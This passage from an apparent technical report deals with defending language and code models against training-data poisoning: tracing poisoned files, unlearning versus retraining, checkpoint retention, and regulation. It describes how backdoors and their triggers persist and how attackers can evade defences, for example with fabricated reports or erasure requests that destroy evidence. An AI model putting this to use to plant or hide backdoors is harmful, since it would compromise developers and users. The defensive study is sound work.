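Shan and colleagues' method did much worse on models that complete computer code. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) found in *Beware What You Autocomplete* that it missed 17% to 89% of the poisoned files, depending on the attack. In most tests, they hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones, a much smaller share than in the earlier experiments.

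Their own method, CodeTracer, doesn't use gradients at all. It starts from a single unsafe completion that a user has reported:

1. A language model describes the flaw in the completion and picks out the harmful lines, c.
2. The method cuts every training file d into pieces d_1, d_2 and so on, each about the size of a function. It computes an embedding f of each piece and scores the file by its most similar piece:

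   score(d) = max over i of cos(f(c), f(d_i))

3. A language model reads the 500 files with the highest scores and judges whether each contains the same unsafe logic.

Scoring pieces of files instead of whole files matters because the harmful lines may be a small part of a long file. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files in any of 24 combinations of attack and flaw. Each investigation took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33. Removing the files it flagged brought the attacks' success rate to at most 3%. CodeTracer also kept working when the number of clean files grew to 8 million.

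The reported false positive rates round to zero, but poisoned files are so rare that many of the flagged files can still be clean. In one test, the method flagged nearly all of the 20 poisoned files and 40 of the 80,000 clean ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged files were clean. A person can easily read 60 files, and should do so before anyone blames the contributors.

CodeTracer has two weaknesses that seem hard to avoid. An attacker could report a fabricated completion so that the developer removes honest data, which is another reason for human review. The method also assumes that poisoned data resembles the harmful output it causes, so it would probably have found nothing in Clarke and colleagues' experiment, where training on lists of numbers made a model answer in German.

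Training data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output, could in principle find such data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) estimates these contributions from gradients of a model's internal representations and tests the approach on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Since nobody knows the true causes of behaviour learned from ordinary web text, the study plants harmful or poisoned examples and checks whether the method ranks them highest.

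The ranking depends on how the investigator describes the behaviour. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) trained models on a mixture of clean examples, examples with wrong answers and examples with mismatched explanations. No single measure of behaviour was best at finding both kinds of corruption. An investigator who asks only which data made the model give a wrong answer may therefore overlook data that corrupted its reasoning.

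Attribution methods also differ from one another. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, from November 2026, warns that relying on one type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the conclusion they want. A developer in a dispute with a supplier has a motive to do that. It would be fairer to choose more than one method in advance, then confirm the result by retraining without the suspect data.

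In federated learning, the source of the poisoning is a participant rather than a document. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* presents FLForensics, a method for finding the responsible participants after a poisoned model is in use. Such methods generally need records of each participant's updates, but secure aggregation hides those updates.

### Unlearning as an alternative to retraining

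Once the developer knows which data was poisoned, the thorough remedy is to retrain the model without it. Machine unlearning is meant to get the same result with much less computation by adjusting the existing model, but so far it is not a reliable substitute.

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a small language model. Even with a complete list of the poisoned items and up to 10% of the computation of the original training, none of the methods matched retraining across the different attacks.

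Success depended on the kind of poison. In one test, poison meant to damage an image classifier's overall accuracy had reduced it to 69.6%. Continuing to train on the clean data brought it back to 86.7%, not far below the 89.2% that retraining achieved. Continued training usually failed against poison aimed at particular inputs. Gradient ascent, which tries to reverse what the model learned from the poisoned items, reduced the image classifier to random guessing.

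Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. Poison moves the weights farther than the same amount of clean data does, so a small budget isn't enough to move them back. Poison also moves the weights roughly at right angles to the directions clean data moves them, so more clean training does little to reverse the change. The evidence for both explanations comes from simple models, but it fits Souly and colleagues' finding that clean text between poisoned documents hardly weakened the attack.

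Common tests of unlearning can miss the remaining effects of poison. One checks whether an outsider can tell that an item was in the training data. Most of the eight methods looked successful on that test, although a more sensitive one still found traces of the poison. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that unlearned models can remain distinguishable from retrained ones even when all the data was clean. A developer should therefore judge the repair by whether the attack still works.

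Removing a backdoor works much better when the trigger is known. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) trained models to state their own triggers, then trained them against those triggers. The attacks' success rates fell to between 0% and 5.1% in five poisoned models, without much loss of general ability. This training can target the backdoor directly, whereas a method given only a list of documents to delete has to infer what the model learned from them.

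Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested whether unlearning one known backdoor also removes unknown ones. They planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, then taught the models to ignore one trigger at a time. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Training on clean text alone had no such effect. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of others. The researchers suggest that developers could deliberately plant and then remove backdoors to weaken any that an attacker has planted. This method can't yet guarantee that an unknown backdoor is gone.

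### When some of the poison remains

Even full retraining fails if the investigator has missed too much of the poison. In experiments in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, the attacker had manipulated 1% of the training data. Removing 80% of the manipulated items and retraining did not eliminate the harm, because the new model learned it again from the remaining 20%. Schoepf and Foster (2024) make the same point about triggers in *Potion*.

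This could happen to a language model. If an attacker plants 2,500 documents and the investigator finds 90% of them, the remaining 250 are as many as Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor. It therefore seems safest to remove everything a malicious source supplied, not just the documents that a tracing method has flagged.

Unlearning may occasionally do better than retraining in this situation. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the weights most associated with the known poison, removed one image backdoor when the defender had identified only 10% of the poisoned items. Schoepf and Foster refined this method and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. However, *MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods on image classifiers, found that their ability to remove poison varied greatly with the attack and its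 setting, so success on one kind of backdoor is not a good guide to others.

Unlearning is a reasonable stopgap. The developer can use it to suppress a known trigger within hours, and can restrict what the model may do while retraining it properly.

### How many old versions to keep

Rolling back requires a version from before the attack. Suppose the assistant is updated each week by training the same model further, and a supplier's poison first enters version 1. The alarm goes off 26 weeks later, just after the release of version 26. That delay is close to the average of almost 28 weeks for the slow supplier in the earlier CUSUM example.

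All 26 versions are now suspect, and the newest clean one is version 0. A developer who keeps the last eight versions has versions 19 to 26, all of them poisoned. Keeping the last 26 doesn't help either, because the oldest of those is version 1. With a new version every five hours, about 870 versions would be suspect.

The 26-week delay is also only an average. Under the same CUSUM model, about one such attack in 20 would go unnoticed for 65 weeks, 2.5 times as long. The table compares four policies.

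| Versions kept | Number stored | Clean version left after 26 weeks | Clean version left after 65 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last 8 | 8 | No | No |
| The last 26 | 26 | No | No |
| The last 66 | 66 | Yes | Yes |
| The last 8, then every fourth one back to week 68 | 23 | Yes | Yes |

The last policy needs about a third as much storage as the third policy, and the developer goes back at most three weeks further than necessary. Storage isn't a good reason to keep fewer versions, since even 66 versions of a model with 7 billion parameters fit in less than a terabyte. The stored versions need protection because an intruder who can replace them can poison the backup.

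In a real case, the developer wouldn't know that the poison began with version 1. If the backdoor's trigger is known, the developer can test the middle version and keep halving the range, which takes about five tests to find the first version that shows the behaviour. That version may come well after the first poisoned one, because slow poison takes time to build up. Once tracing has identified the bad source, it is safer to use the manifests to find the first version that trained on any of its documents, and roll back to the one before it.

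Returning to version 0 loses half a year of improvements, possibly including fixes for other security problems. To recover them, the developer has to repeat the training on the 260 million documents that have arrived since then, minus the 130,000 from the bad supplier. Until that is finished, users have to use the old version or a restricted form of the current one.

A developer who trains every version from scratch can retrain on the cleaned data without using the old weights, but still needs a safe version to run in the meantime. If the poison was in the supplier's original base model, no version is clean, and the developer has to start again from another model.

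### Rescanning old data with a better detector

A developer who has kept the old data can run each new detector over it, then use the manifests to identify which models trained on anything the detector flags. Old alarms and confirmed attacks are also useful, because a document caught this year may resemble others that passed screening last year.

Rescanning everything can be expensive. One year of the weekly assistant's data is 520 million documents. At the earlier prices for detecting AI-written text, a small detector would cost about $260,000 to run on all of them, and a language model would cost between $9 million and $31 million. Running the small detector first and the language model only on the 1% it flags would cost roughly $350,000 to $570,000. Developers can also start with the data behind models still in use, and wait to rescan until a new detector is clearly better than the last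 one.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep any personal data in a training set no longer than they need it, and in many cases gives people the right to have it erased. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, in *Hard to Forget*, note that strict interpretations of this right extend to models trained on the data. They also show that an attacker can exploit the duty to delete by designing data that makes later unlearning take more computation.

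If a developer deletes a document but keeps its hash, they can later check whether a known document was in the training set, but they can't run a new detector on the hash. Embeddings would allow some later tests, although they may reveal parts of the original text. Regulators may also treat a hash or an embedding as personal data if someone could link it to a person.

One workable compromise is to base the retention period on the detection delay. In the example above, a developer could justify keeping documents for about 65 weeks on security grounds, with access limited to investigators, and then delete those with personal data. It could keep public documents without personal data for longer. An attacker may also submit an erasure request to get rid of evidence. The GDPR's exception for data needed in legal claims could cover documents under investigation.

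### Laws and standards

The European Union's AI Act contains the most direct legal requirement. For high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or to run critical infrastructure, Article 15 requires cybersecurity measures that include, where appropriate, ways to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data or pre-trained components. Article 10 covers the origin of training data. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, under a written monitoring plan.

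These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. Separate cybersecurity duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025.

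The Act requires providers to keep the automatic logs of a high-risk system's operation for at least six months, which is about as long as the 26-week delay in the example. A provider who keeps them only for the minimum period could be deleting logs from the start of an attack just as the attack is detected. The Act doesn't specify how many model versions to keep or how quickly a provider must detect poisoning.

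Technical standards are more specific about records, though voluntary. NIST's SP 800-218A, a 2024 guide to secure development for generative AI, recommends checking data for signs of poisoning and tampering before training, tracking its provenance where known, and protecting the integrity of released models.

In January 2026, the European standards organisation ETSI announced EN 304 223, a standard for the security of AI systems that builds on a technical specification from April 2025. The standard asks developers to document where they obtained public training data, including details such as the web address and time of collection, because they are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. They can then use this record to check whether a reported attack reached their data. The standard also asks developers to publish hashes of the model components they release, and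 operators to examine their logs for changes in behaviour, including any that poisoning may have caused.
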